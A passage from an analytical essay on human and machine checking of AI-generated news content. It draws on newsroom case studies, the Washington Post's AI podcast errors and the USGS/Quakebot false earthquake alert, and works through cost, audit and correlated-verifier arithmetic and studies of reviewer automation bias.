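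The usual faults at BT are clumsy grammar and summaries that leave out what the reporter considers the main point. The reporter is well placed to notice such omissions. BT's development editor said that hallucinations almost never occur. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that they are "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner can't tell whether BT has few fabrications because the task is narrow or because its checkers know the material. BT may also have missed some, since its estimate is an impression based on the errors people noticed.

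Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work, and he contrasts BT with offices where the checker first has to work out what a right answer would look like. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees, rework used up nearly 40 percent of the time that AI had saved. In a survey by BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 1,150 US employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. These are self-reports about longer documents, as Trattner says, so document length could explain much of the difference. A fairer test would give the same BT summaries to their authors and to other reporters, then compare how long each group took and which errors it found.

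I suspect the claim about cost would survive that test. But the cheapest check may not find the most errors. Authors are well placed to find the machine's mistakes, but they may overlook their own. If a reporter wrote that a council will vote on Tuesday when the vote is on Thursday, the summary will contain the same error, and she will approve it because it matches both her story and her memory. She may also fail to notice that the summary never explains who the mayor's opponent is, because she already knows.

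The arrangement also depends on the author being available. When nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike in December 2024, management allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe photographs, though Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that management disputes the details. If the allegation is right, many of the people best able to check those headlines were on strike.

Sometimes no person has done the research behind the text being checked. Before elections, Norwegian news sites publish political quizzes that show readers which party they agree with most. In 2025, TV2 had a student intern make its quiz. She had political experience but none in political journalism. She used two AI tools to find her way through the party programmes and write summaries, which she then rephrased. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that she asked follow-up questions when something looked wrong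 to her, but did not do so consistently when nothing did. The quiz, which users completed 918,000 times, had four or five errors that she attributed to her own checking or to a problem of definition.

NRK's quiz maker had much more experience than anyone else in the study and got the least use out of AI. He found that the tool made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had already added parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to help, which left him with "an insane amount of work". So checking isn't always faster than writing, even for an expert. A summary of one's own article is easy to check because the writer already knows what the article says, but nobody knows every party's programme by heart. A service should test the check on real items before it promises time savings.

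### An independent editor

An editor who didn't write the item can find both the author's mistakes and the machine's, and is more likely than the author to notice an unexplained name, a legal risk or a figure that seems odd. This check takes longer because the editor has to learn what the author already knows. The one or two minutes BT spends on each summary is enough to catch a garbled sentence but probably not to compare every fact with the story. Even a two-minute check can delay an item by an hour if the only editor on duty is busy with a court case.

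All four newsrooms in the Norwegian study had guidelines that required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and any exceptions to be clearly marked. In practice, the check depended a lot on who did it. When the intern sent TV2's quiz around for comments, an economics journalist pointed out that one question contained "working capital", a phrase that opponents of the wealth tax use as an argument. The intern, who said she wasn't very good at economic policy, took the phrase out. TV2 could have satisfied its approval rule without showing the quiz to that journalist.

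Reisjå and Løvlie point out that this success depended on the journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the advice, and TV2 still employing somebody who knew economics. They worry that newsrooms that adopt AI to save time will lose that time, trust and expertise.

The second reader also has to be independent of the machine. Dagbladet's quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and checked the facts himself wherever their answers differed. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but it misses cases where both systems make the same mistake. Colleagues then checked his quiz before publication, and he didn't know whether they had used AI to do it. If they had, the same tool may have checked its own work while Dagbladet believed a person had done so.

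The study covers nine people's accounts of their own work. The first author was on leave from a job at NRK and had once worked for VG, which gave her access but also a connection to the people she was studying. Reisjå and Løvlie argue that newsrooms are most careful during an election, so errors that get through then will get through at other times too. That may not follow, because an election quiz is a large job that happens every few years, and the quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had never made one before. People who check the same kind of summary every day may do better because they have practice, or worse because they get bored.

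Some work falls between the author's check and the editor's. Dagbladet has a tool that takes a story from another outlet, such as the Daily Mail, and returns a draft in seconds, which a reporter then edits and posts. Some reporters have produced three of these in an evening alongside other work. The paper's AI manager says reporters must know the story they put into the tool. They still know it only from reading it, so they can check that the draft matches the original but have no notes or memory of their own to compare it with.

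### Monitoring after publication

Monitoring after publication adds no delay, and it is the only point at which a service can draw on what its users know. However, errors can harm the people who see them before someone corrects them.

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, accepts this drawback for the sake of speed. Its software automatically publishes most US earthquakes that meet its quality standards, and seismologists remove the false ones. When a magnitude 3.5 earthquake struck San Leandro, California, in August 2011, the first automatic result was ready 3 minutes and 40 seconds later. A seismologist confirmed it about 21 minutes after the earthquake. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the news to subscribers by more than a quarter of an hour. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* adds that, in the agency's experience, stricter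 automatic standards hold back real earthquakes.

Monitoring can be quick. In March 2012, seismic waves from a large earthquake in Mexico led the software to report three earthquakes in Southern California that hadn't happened, and analysts cancelled all three within five minutes. But a correction helps only if it reaches the people who received the error. In May 2015, a seismologist on duty cancelled a false California earthquake within 15 minutes, but a software fault stopped the cancellation from reaching email subscribers.

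The people who monitor the system also make mistakes. About three hours after the San Leandro earthquake, an analyst doing a routine review deleted it by accident, and the system told everyone who had received the original alert that the earthquake was a mistake. In Utah in 2010, a staff member confirmed an earthquake that hadn't occurred, and cancelling the report took about 35 minutes. The errata list only failures, so they can't show how often such errors happen, but they do show that an item labelled as reviewed by a person can still be wrong.

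Monitoring is weaker still for a personalised product. An error in an earthquake alert reaches thousands of people, one of whom will probably complain, but if an answer or recording is made for one user, only that user can find an error in it, unless staff sample the output.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which gives each user of its app a spoken news briefing based on their reading history and chosen topics. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, explains that one language model turns a Post story into a short script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Because each episode is made for a single user, journalists can't listen to every one before it is released, so the decision that mattered was whether to launch the podcast at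 all.

The Post tested the product in three rounds, and between 68 and 84 percent of scripts failed, according to Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product*. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and were told to fail it when in doubt. Some scripts may therefore have failed over something small, so the figures don't measure the rate of serious errors. But even if half of the failures in the best round came from excessive caution, about a third of that round's scripts still weren't fit to publish.

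The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning of errors, and promised to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

Within 48 hours, staff were reporting mistakes. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) lists mispronunciations, invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. Monitoring after publication worked in that people found errors quickly, but they were learning what the release test had already shown.

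The Post defended the podcast by saying that it was in beta, an early version that users try while the developers improve it, and that companies build digital products this way. This argument is fair for a confusing menu but much weaker for an invented quotation, because listeners cannot know that the quotation is one of the faults being fixed. In the app, the Post advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material, which leaves the check to people who may be driving. The newsroom's union asked why it should support technology held to a lower standard than written stories, which the paper corrects if they contain errors.

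The service should set a pass mark for each type of fault before seeing the results of a release test. The Post, for example, might have tolerated a mispronounced name in one script in ten but no invented quotations in the whole sample. A single pass-or-fail grade hides this difference. Without limits agreed in advance, a team that wants to launch can treat any faults found as things to fix later.

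A journalist might also have been able to check the podcast earlier in production. Chappell says the software writes a script for a single story before it assembles the final script. If everyone who gets that story hears the same script, the reporter who wrote the story could approve that script once, much as reporters at BT do. Letting listeners choose lengths and hosts would multiply the versions, so the Post might have had to offer fewer options. That would have made the podcast less personal but allowed a person to check it.

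### The earthquake of 1925

At 4:49 p.m. on June 21, 2017, USGS sent its subscribers an alert about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been refining the earthquake's location, and when the catalogue entry changed, the notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent the alert. USGS confirms the false alert and its cause.

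The Los Angeles Times had a program called Quakebot that filled in a template whenever USGS reported an earthquake above a certain size. Quakebot wrote a story from a false USGS alert about a massive California earthquake, and the paper sent out an automated tweet. The Times soon deleted the tweet and explained in further tweets, reproduced by TheWrap (2017), that its algorithm writes stories from USGS alerts and that this alert was incorrect. The paper retracted the story after 20 minutes, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*. USGS announced the false alarm on Twitter shortly after the alert, but emailed a correction only about an hour after its original email, the Anchorage Daily News (2017) reported.

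Quakebot worked as designed. A release test with accurate alerts would not have revealed a problem, and a second program that compared the story with the alert would have passed the story because the two matched. The error was in the source data, so that was the place to check for it.

Quakebot's author, Ken Schwencke, had already told Slate (2014) that it sometimes wrote reports from false alerts. At that time its drafts waited for a human editor's approval, according to Gizmodo's *A Robot Was The First To Report On The L.A. Earthquake*. The wait doesn't seem to have delayed publication much. When an earthquake shook Los Angeles in March 2014, the Times still published three minutes before the Los Angeles Daily News, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. By 2017, at least the tweet was going out automatically.

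People who looked at the alert had good reasons to doubt it. Because it was dated June 29, 2025, few news organisations reacted to it directly, according to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*. The earthquake never appeared on the USGS website, and the emails include a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, as CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* notes. People in Los Angeles should also have noticed an earthquake larger than the one that devastated Northridge in 1994. In *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara*, Sheppard (2017) asked readers of the local television station KABC whether they had felt it and said that the station's staff had not.

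A rule that rejects any earthquake with a future date would have taken minutes to write and would have stopped this story without delaying a real one. It wouldn't have stopped the false earthquakes of 2015, which had believable dates and magnitudes and also appeared on the USGS website. For those, the Times would have needed a person to look for reports of shaking or to wait for a seismologist.

The paper could keep the fast route for small earthquakes and hold stories about large ones for an editor. Large earthquakes are rare, so this would add little work, though somebody would have to be on call at night. It would also delay stories when readers most want them. I think a few minutes' delay is acceptable because a newspaper story isn't an emergency warning, but a service that people rely on to take cover would need a different arrangement. The editor's screen should also show the date of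 the earthquake and whether a seismologist has reviewed it, since the editor may otherwise approve a well-written story about an earthquake that happened 92 years ago.

### Matching the check to the service

Where to put the human check depends mostly on how long an item can wait and how many people will receive it. Checking a summary that 50,000 people will read is easily worth two minutes of a reporter's time, but checking an answer for one person usually isn't. The people running a service that answers users individually therefore have to do most of their checking before launch.

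| Type of service | Main human check | Other checks to add | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template stories from a data feed | Source data and template rules | Random audit of published stories | Wrong figures that look plausible |
| Urgent alerts | Rules on the source data, with an editor's approval for extreme events | Monitoring, and corrections sent to everyone who got the alert | False alerts with believable details |
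| Summaries of a newsroom's own stories | The reporter who wrote the story | A second look by an editor | Mistakes already in the story |
| Headlines and search terms in large numbers | The journalist responsible for the article | A machine check beforehand | Errors that the second model and a hurried journalist both miss |
| Rewrites of other outlets' stories | An editor who knows the subject and has the original open | A machine check of names, figures and quotations | Errors in the original |
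| Election quizzes and similar reference work | Specialists in each subject, working without the tool that wrote the draft | A release test with real users | Slanted wording outside the specialists' fields |
| Chatbots and personalised audio | A release test with a pass mark set in advance, repeated after every change | A machine check of each item, and regular sampling by staff | Rare errors that only one user sees |

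## Deciding how much to check

A service that has chosen where to check may not have enough staff to check every item there. If staff pick the items at random, the arithmetic is:

residual error rate = p(1 − c·d)

Here p is the raw error rate, c is the share of items that staff check, and d is the share of errors in those items that staff find and fix. d can be smaller than the detection rate because a reviewer may spot a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong one. If p is 4 percent and d is 60 percent, checking half the items leaves 2.8 percent of them faulty, and checking all of them leaves 1.6 percent. As before, this assumes that each faulty item has one error and that reviewers add no new ones.

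### When a check pays

Suppose the machine makes errors in a fraction p of items, reviewers fix a fraction d of the errors in the items they check, and each published error does L dollars of harm. Checking one item prevents p·d errors on average, so a check is worthwhile when p·d·L is greater than its cost, including any harm from the delay. If p is 4 percent and d is 60 percent, each check prevents an average of 0.024 errors, so staff have to check about 42 items to prevent one error. If a check costs $1, the break-even value of L is about $42. It rises to about $83 if reviewers fix only 30 percent of errors, and to about $167 if they still fix 60 percent but the machine makes errors in only 1 percent of items.

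This condition doesn't depend on the share c, so if checking one random item is worth the money, the service should check them all, and otherwise it should check none, apart from an audit. A newsroom that reads a random tenth of its output lowers the error rate only from 4 percent to 3.76 percent. Checking only some items makes sense when staff can tell which ones are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm, or when reviewers get worse as their workload grows.

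### A worked example

A hypothetical service publishes 1,000 items a day, of which 40 contain an error. A person takes two minutes to check an item, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Checking everything takes 33 hours a day, which is more than four people's full-time work. If the checkers catch 60 percent of the errors, they fix 24 and the other 16 reach users.

The service could instead run a machine check that flags 150 items, including 32 of the 40 faulty ones, and have people check only the flagged items. If they fix 75 percent of the flagged errors, they also fix 24 and leave 16, but the work takes five hours. The higher fix rate assumes that a flag helps people see what is wrong. If it doesn't, and they fix 60 percent, about 21 errors remain.

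The break-even value now differs for flagged and unflagged items. About 21 percent of the flagged items are faulty, so checking one is worthwhile if an error does more than about $6 of harm. Fewer than 1 percent of the 850 unflagged items are faulty, so their break-even value is about $177, even if reviewers still fix 60 percent of the errors. They may fix fewer, because errors the machine missed could also be harder for people to see.

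### Auditing what the machine did not flag

Of the 16 remaining errors, eight are in flagged items that people checked and eight are in items the machine never flagged. Nobody at the service has looked at the unflagged items, so only a random audit or a user complaint can reveal those errors.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The service can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. The general formula, known as the rule of three, puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by n after n items without an error. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, auditors would need to check about 3,000 items and find no errors.

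In the example, the error rate among unflagged items is 0.94 percent, so an audit of 300 should find about three errors, though it has a 6 percent chance of finding none. Even if auditors find exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 percent. A careful audit might take five minutes an item, or 25 hours for 300. Auditors could spread this over a month by checking ten items a day, which would take 50 minutes. Pooling the month's results makes sense only if the system didn't change in that time.

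The rule also holds only if the auditors miss nothing. If they find only 80 percent of errors, a clean audit of 300 items puts the limit at 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. If they do no better than the reviewers in the example, the limit is about 1.7 percent. Auditors therefore need more time than reviewers, and they shouldn't know which items the machine flagged. Software should draw the sample, because editors tend to choose stories that interest them.

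The audit should also sample flagged items after people have checked them. Eight errors in 150 checked items is a rate of 5.3 percent, which is higher than the raw rate for the whole feed and almost six times the rate among items that nobody read. Users may wrongly assume that the checked items are the safer ones.

### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check can catch errors that the first one missed. If two checks each miss 40 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Of the 40 errors in the example, six or seven would get past both checks.

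Some errors are harder than others for any reviewer to see. Suppose half the errors are glaring and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 70 percent. Each reviewer then misses 40 percent of all errors. Together, they miss 1 percent of the glaring errors and 49 percent of the subtle ones, or 25 percent overall. If all errors were equally hard to see, they would together miss 16 percent. The combined rate is higher here even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

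Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. If each check misses a share m of errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

The correlation ρ between two checks' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the second check catches nothing that the first missed. If each check's miss rate m is 40 percent and ρ is 0.3, about 23 percent of errors get past both checks. Each added check helps less, because the remaining errors are the ones this kind of check tends to miss. In one of Han's calculations, half of all answers start out wrong and each check misses 30 percent of the wrong ones. After five checks, 0.24 percent of the approved answers would be wrong if the misses were independent, but 4.7 percent would be wrong if the correlation were 0.3. Han tested the theory only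 on simulated data.

Measurements on real models suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors may be cases where people disagree.

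*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten models that chose the better of two answers. Together, the ten models provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges. Neither study had models look for mistakes in a text, but both give a service reason to put less weight on unanimous approval by several models.

Han recommends making checks less alike, for instance by changing the model family, the kind of input or the source of evidence. Changing the family may not be enough, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across families, prompt styles and training seeds. New evidence looks better, because a program that recalculates a percentage from the company's accounts can catch an error that every model reading only the finished story misses. Having the writing model check itself is probably the weakest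 option. Han cites Tsui's study of 14 open models, in which 64.5 percent of the models' own errors survived self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

### What machine checks find

The worked example assumes that the machine check finds 80 percent of errors. Researchers can measure this rate by planting errors in texts and counting how many the software reports. Most of these tests use scientific papers, which are much longer than news items, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a check would work on news.

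For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 AI systems, which found between 30 and 71 of the errors. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covered 74 papers in eight fields and whose best configuration found 71.6 percent. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the best results were 70.6 percent on astrophysics papers and 81.1 percent on machine-learning papers. So 80 percent is possible, but it is close to the best result in these tests. At 60 percent, the service in the example would flag 24 errors, fix 18 and publish 22.

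Pooling the output of all 11 systems in Litvak's test raised the number of errors found to 93, so the systems did not all catch the same ones. But all 11 missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance. If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance of even one error escaping all 11 would have been under 2 percent. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

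Pooling the systems' comments also gives people a lot to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, which would take one person about 121 hours at two minutes each. Many comments were probably duplicates, and some may have identified real faults that were in the papers from the start. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so this test doesn't show how much of that time would be wasted.

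Overall detection rates can hide large differences between kinds of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that an automatic detector of invented figures in financial text missed about 1 percent of overt errors but 47 percent of those that required checking the absolute size of a number. That test used only 50 samples, but the gap is too large to ignore. An earnings service could catch nearly all glaring mistakes and still publish many plausible but wrong figures.

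The share of errors a machine check finds also depends on the model and its instructions. With the same one-sentence prompt, the three leading models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Giving Claude Code, a coding agent, a long set of instructions instead of that sentence raised its detection rate by more than 30 points. Even then, it never retrieved the cited papers, although it had access to them. On astrophysics papers it found 27 percent of the citation errors, while a system that had to retrieve each cited paper found 47 percent. A service that wants its machine check to consult the source should build that step into the program instead of leaving it to the model.

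### False alarms

In the example, the machine check wrongly flags 118 of the 960 sound items, or 12.3 percent. Its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is only 21 percent. That looks poor beside the result in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a checker built to find mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of that checker's 316 flags, a precision of 83.2 percent.

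The two figures aren't comparable. Bianchi and colleagues took their flags from 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, and it flagged something in over 99 percent of all the papers they studied. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If half the items in the worked example were faulty, the same machine check would have a precision of 87 percent. In a separate test, Bianchi and colleagues' checker detected 60 percent of 90 planted errors.

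A service therefore needs to know what share of sound items a machine check flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this for software that looks for false citations. The table applies three of its results to the worked example, still assuming that people fix 75 percent of flagged errors. Checking citations differs from checking news, but the figures show how false alarms affect the workload.

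| Check | Errors found | Sound items flagged | Items for people to check | Staff time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | – | – | 1,000 | 33 hours | 16 |
| Machine check in the worked example | 80% | 12.3% | 150 | 5 hours | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 67 | 2.2 hours | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 191 | 6.4 hours | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 710 | 24 hours | 13 |

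Sonnet and DeepSeek find almost the same share of errors, but DeepSeek creates nearly four times as much work. The last column probably also overstates DeepSeek's performance, because only one in 20 of its flags would be right, and people who dismiss 19 false alarms in a row may dismiss the correct flag too.

A more sensitive check can still be worth its extra false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on real peer reviews that contained 20 fabrications. One detector found all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 22.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 with a rate of 0.3 percent. In the worked example, the more sensitive detector would send people about 215 more items a day and lead them to fix four or five more errors, at roughly $48 per additional error fixed. It is the better choice if a published error does more than $48 of harm. But the rule of three applies here too. A detector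 that finds 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent, so its advantage may be smaller than the test results suggest.

False-alarm rates also change over time. Kim and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Older models also flagged many papers because they were published after the models' training ended. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41 to 76 percent on such papers. News services could face the same problem, because nearly all their items are newer than the model that checks them.

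### Finding an error and fixing it

Software that finds an error may not be able to repair it. Bianchi and colleagues had their checker propose corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes. It proposed 207, and 157 were right. If the checker found 60 percent of errors and a service applied such corrections automatically, d would be only about 39 percent. The service would also publish the wrong corrections, including changes to passages that had been right.

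A more cautious program may change almost nothing. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a system in which two language models compare each claim with the source article, Wikipedia and web results, and a third rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts. The system left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged. On the 57 faulty ones, the average score for contradicting a correct summary fell only from 72 to 69 out of 100. Three human evaluators still rated the corrected summaries as more reliable, at 4.08 against 3.72 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with so few edits. A service that had assumed a d of 60 percent for this system would have badly underestimated how many errors it was publishing.

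A service can easily test its own system by planting errors, because staff know the right answers. But Han argues that the test should use errors the writing model has made, since a similar checking model is most likely to miss those. The service can collect them from its audits.

### When a flag ends the review

If people check flagged items first, the service has to decide whether those items also get an ordinary review. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this choice for the US food-assistance programme. In the main version, reviewers first check whatever the AI has flagged and then search only the unflagged cases for errors.

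Under the starting assumptions, 26 of 27 jurisdictions got their error rates below the federal threshold. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 80 to 60 percent, the number fell to 25. Lowering the share of flagged errors that people corrected by 20 percentage points brought it down to 24. Ordinary review can still catch an error that the AI misses if the case has no other flag, but no later step catches a flagged error that a person fails to correct. In another version, reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. All 27 jurisdictions then reached the target, though most needed more staff time. Every detection and correction rate in the simulation is assumed, so it can't show how well such a system would work in practice.

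An editor in a newsroom might likewise open a flagged story, confirm that the quotation is genuine and approve the story without noticing a wrong date two paragraphs later. The worked example allows two minutes for checking the whole item. If editors check only the flagged sentence, the service will save time but should expect a lower d for any story with a second error.

### Setting risk tiers

A single value of L for everything would make a service spend too much on trivial items and too little on dangerous ones. It can sort its items into tiers instead:

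1. Group items by the worst error they could plausibly contain. A restaurant listing and a restaurant's hygiene record belong in different groups even if the same template produces both.
2. Estimate L for each group. Multiply the number of people who will see an item by the share who will act on an error before a correction reaches them, and then by the harm to each. If 2,000 people read the wrong date for a council meeting and 1 percent make a wasted trip that costs them $5, L is $100. With ten times the audience it is $1,000, and if a correction reaches half of those people in time, it is halved.
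3. Take out the items that could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, such as a wrong medicine dose or a false accusation of a crime. These go into the top tier however few people read them, because a small audience doesn't make an injury acceptable.
4. Measure p and d separately for each remaining group, and work out the break-even values for its flagged and unflagged items.
5. Decide in advance which audit results will move a group to another tier.

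With the figures from the worked example, the tiers would be:

| Harm of one published error | Human check |
|---|---|
| Below $6 | Random audit only |
| $6 to $177 | Every flagged item, with a random audit of the rest |
| Above $177 | Every item, flagged or not |
| Serious and irreversible | A specialist checks every item against the source, and a second check uses different evidence. The item waits if no specialist is available. |

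The estimates of harm can be rough, because the second tier's upper limit is almost 30 times its lower limit. Staff should spend more time on an estimate only when it puts a group close to a boundary between tiers.

If 500 of the service's 1,000 daily items were in the lowest tier, 350 in the next, 100 in the third and 50 in the top one, people would spend two minutes checking each of about 53 flagged items and all 100 items in the third tier. They would also spend six minutes on each item in the top tier and 50 minutes a day on the audit. The total would be about 11 hours a day, a third of the time that full review takes.

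A group should move up a tier as soon as an audit shows that its error rate has pushed it over a boundary. Moving it down should require more evidence, such as 300 audited items from that group with no errors. When a supplier updates the model, the count should start again from zero.

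## Making the reviewer's check catch errors

The thresholds for these tiers assume that reviewers fix 60 percent of the errors in the items they check. If they fixed only a third, the service with 40 faulty items a day would publish 27 of them instead of 16, even after checking every item. In an experiment that closely resembles an editor's job, a group of American doctors fixed about a third of the errors.

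In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it. Four of the drafts contained false statements or harmful omissions. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, a physician missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

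Like an editor, each physician had the relevant knowledge, read a fluent draft and decided what to send. But no real patient was waiting for the reply. With only four faulty drafts, the result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The study had no comparison group that checked a colleague's drafts or wrote replies from scratch, so it shows that experts can miss most errors in machine-written text, but not that they would have missed fewer in text written by a person.

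### Why a fluent draft hides its errors

A reviewer can check a sentence by judging whether it sounds right or by finding the passage in the source that supports it. The first method is much faster, and it will catch an implausible figure, such as revenue of $48 billion for a small pump maker. But it will miss errors that sound right, and language models produce many of these. If Harrow Pumps' revenue rose 9.5 percent and the draft gives 5.9 percent, a reviewer who reads only the draft has no reason to suspect a mistake.

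A person's draft often contains clues about which facts to check. A reporter who isn't sure of a date may leave a gap, add a note to the editor or write "earlier this year". In a language model's draft, a guess can read as smoothly as a fact, so the reviewer can't use the style to decide which sentences need checking.

Automation bias makes this worse, because a reviewer may accept a statement from a machine that they would have questioned from a colleague. Omissions are even harder to catch, because they leave nothing to question, so rereading the draft doesn't reveal them.

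Errors are also rare in a good service. A reviewer who reads 50 items a day with a raw error rate of 1 percent sees a faulty one about every two days. After a hundred sound items, the reviewer may reasonably expect the next to be sound and may read it less carefully. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. The doctors might have done even worse if only one draft in a hundred had been faulty.

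### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of being told that a machine did the work separately from the effect of the work itself. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an algorithm had. The mark was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

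The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was about 1.4 points when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 when it supposedly came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22 percent. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

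The label's effect seems real, but it is small compared with the error that remained under either label. The suggested mark was wrong by three points. Teachers who thought a colleague had set it were still out by an average of about 1.4 points in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one, although they had the correct answers in front of them. Goulas and colleagues find that the teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. Some may have had other reasons for their marks, such as wanting to encourage a weak student, and no group marked the exercise without a suggestion for comparison. Even so, a newsroom shouldn't expect that removing the AI label from a draft will be enough to make reviewers careful.

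The paper's explanation for the effect is less convincing. A statistical analysis attributes most of it to teachers believing the algorithm was more able than a colleague who made the same harsh mistake. Yet the paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had already given.

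The label affected the teachers even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubted that it was ethical to do so. The effect was clear among teachers who reported high technological literacy and among those with postgraduate degrees, but not among those with less technological literacy or education. But the differences between these groups are uncertain. A service can't assume that the staff who know most about AI will be its best reviewers.

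Marking resembles one part of an editor's work, checking a figure against available evidence. It was easier than most editing because the teachers knew which figure to check and had a list that gave the answer. But they may have tried less hard than they would at work, because each marked only one exercise in a survey and the mark didn't affect a real student. News summaries have no obvious equivalent of a harsh mark, so the difference between harsh and lenient errors may not apply to editing.

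### Accepting wrong answers

A widely repeated figure is that people follow faulty AI 79.8 percent of the time. It comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which calls the habit of adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Its three experiments used reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

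In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. When it was set to be wrong, people consulted it on 52.8 percent of questions and gave its answer on 79.8 percent of those. They therefore consulted and followed it on about 42 percent of all the questions where it was set to be wrong.

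Even that overstates the harm, because people working alone got more than half the questions wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. The change in correct answers is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 percent right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be faulty. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered the share of correct answers by about 14 percentage points.

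Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were faulty. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone. The physicians who trusted the drafts they had failed to correct showed a similar pattern. A newsroom that surveys its editors about an AI tool will learn whether they like it but little about how many errors they catch.

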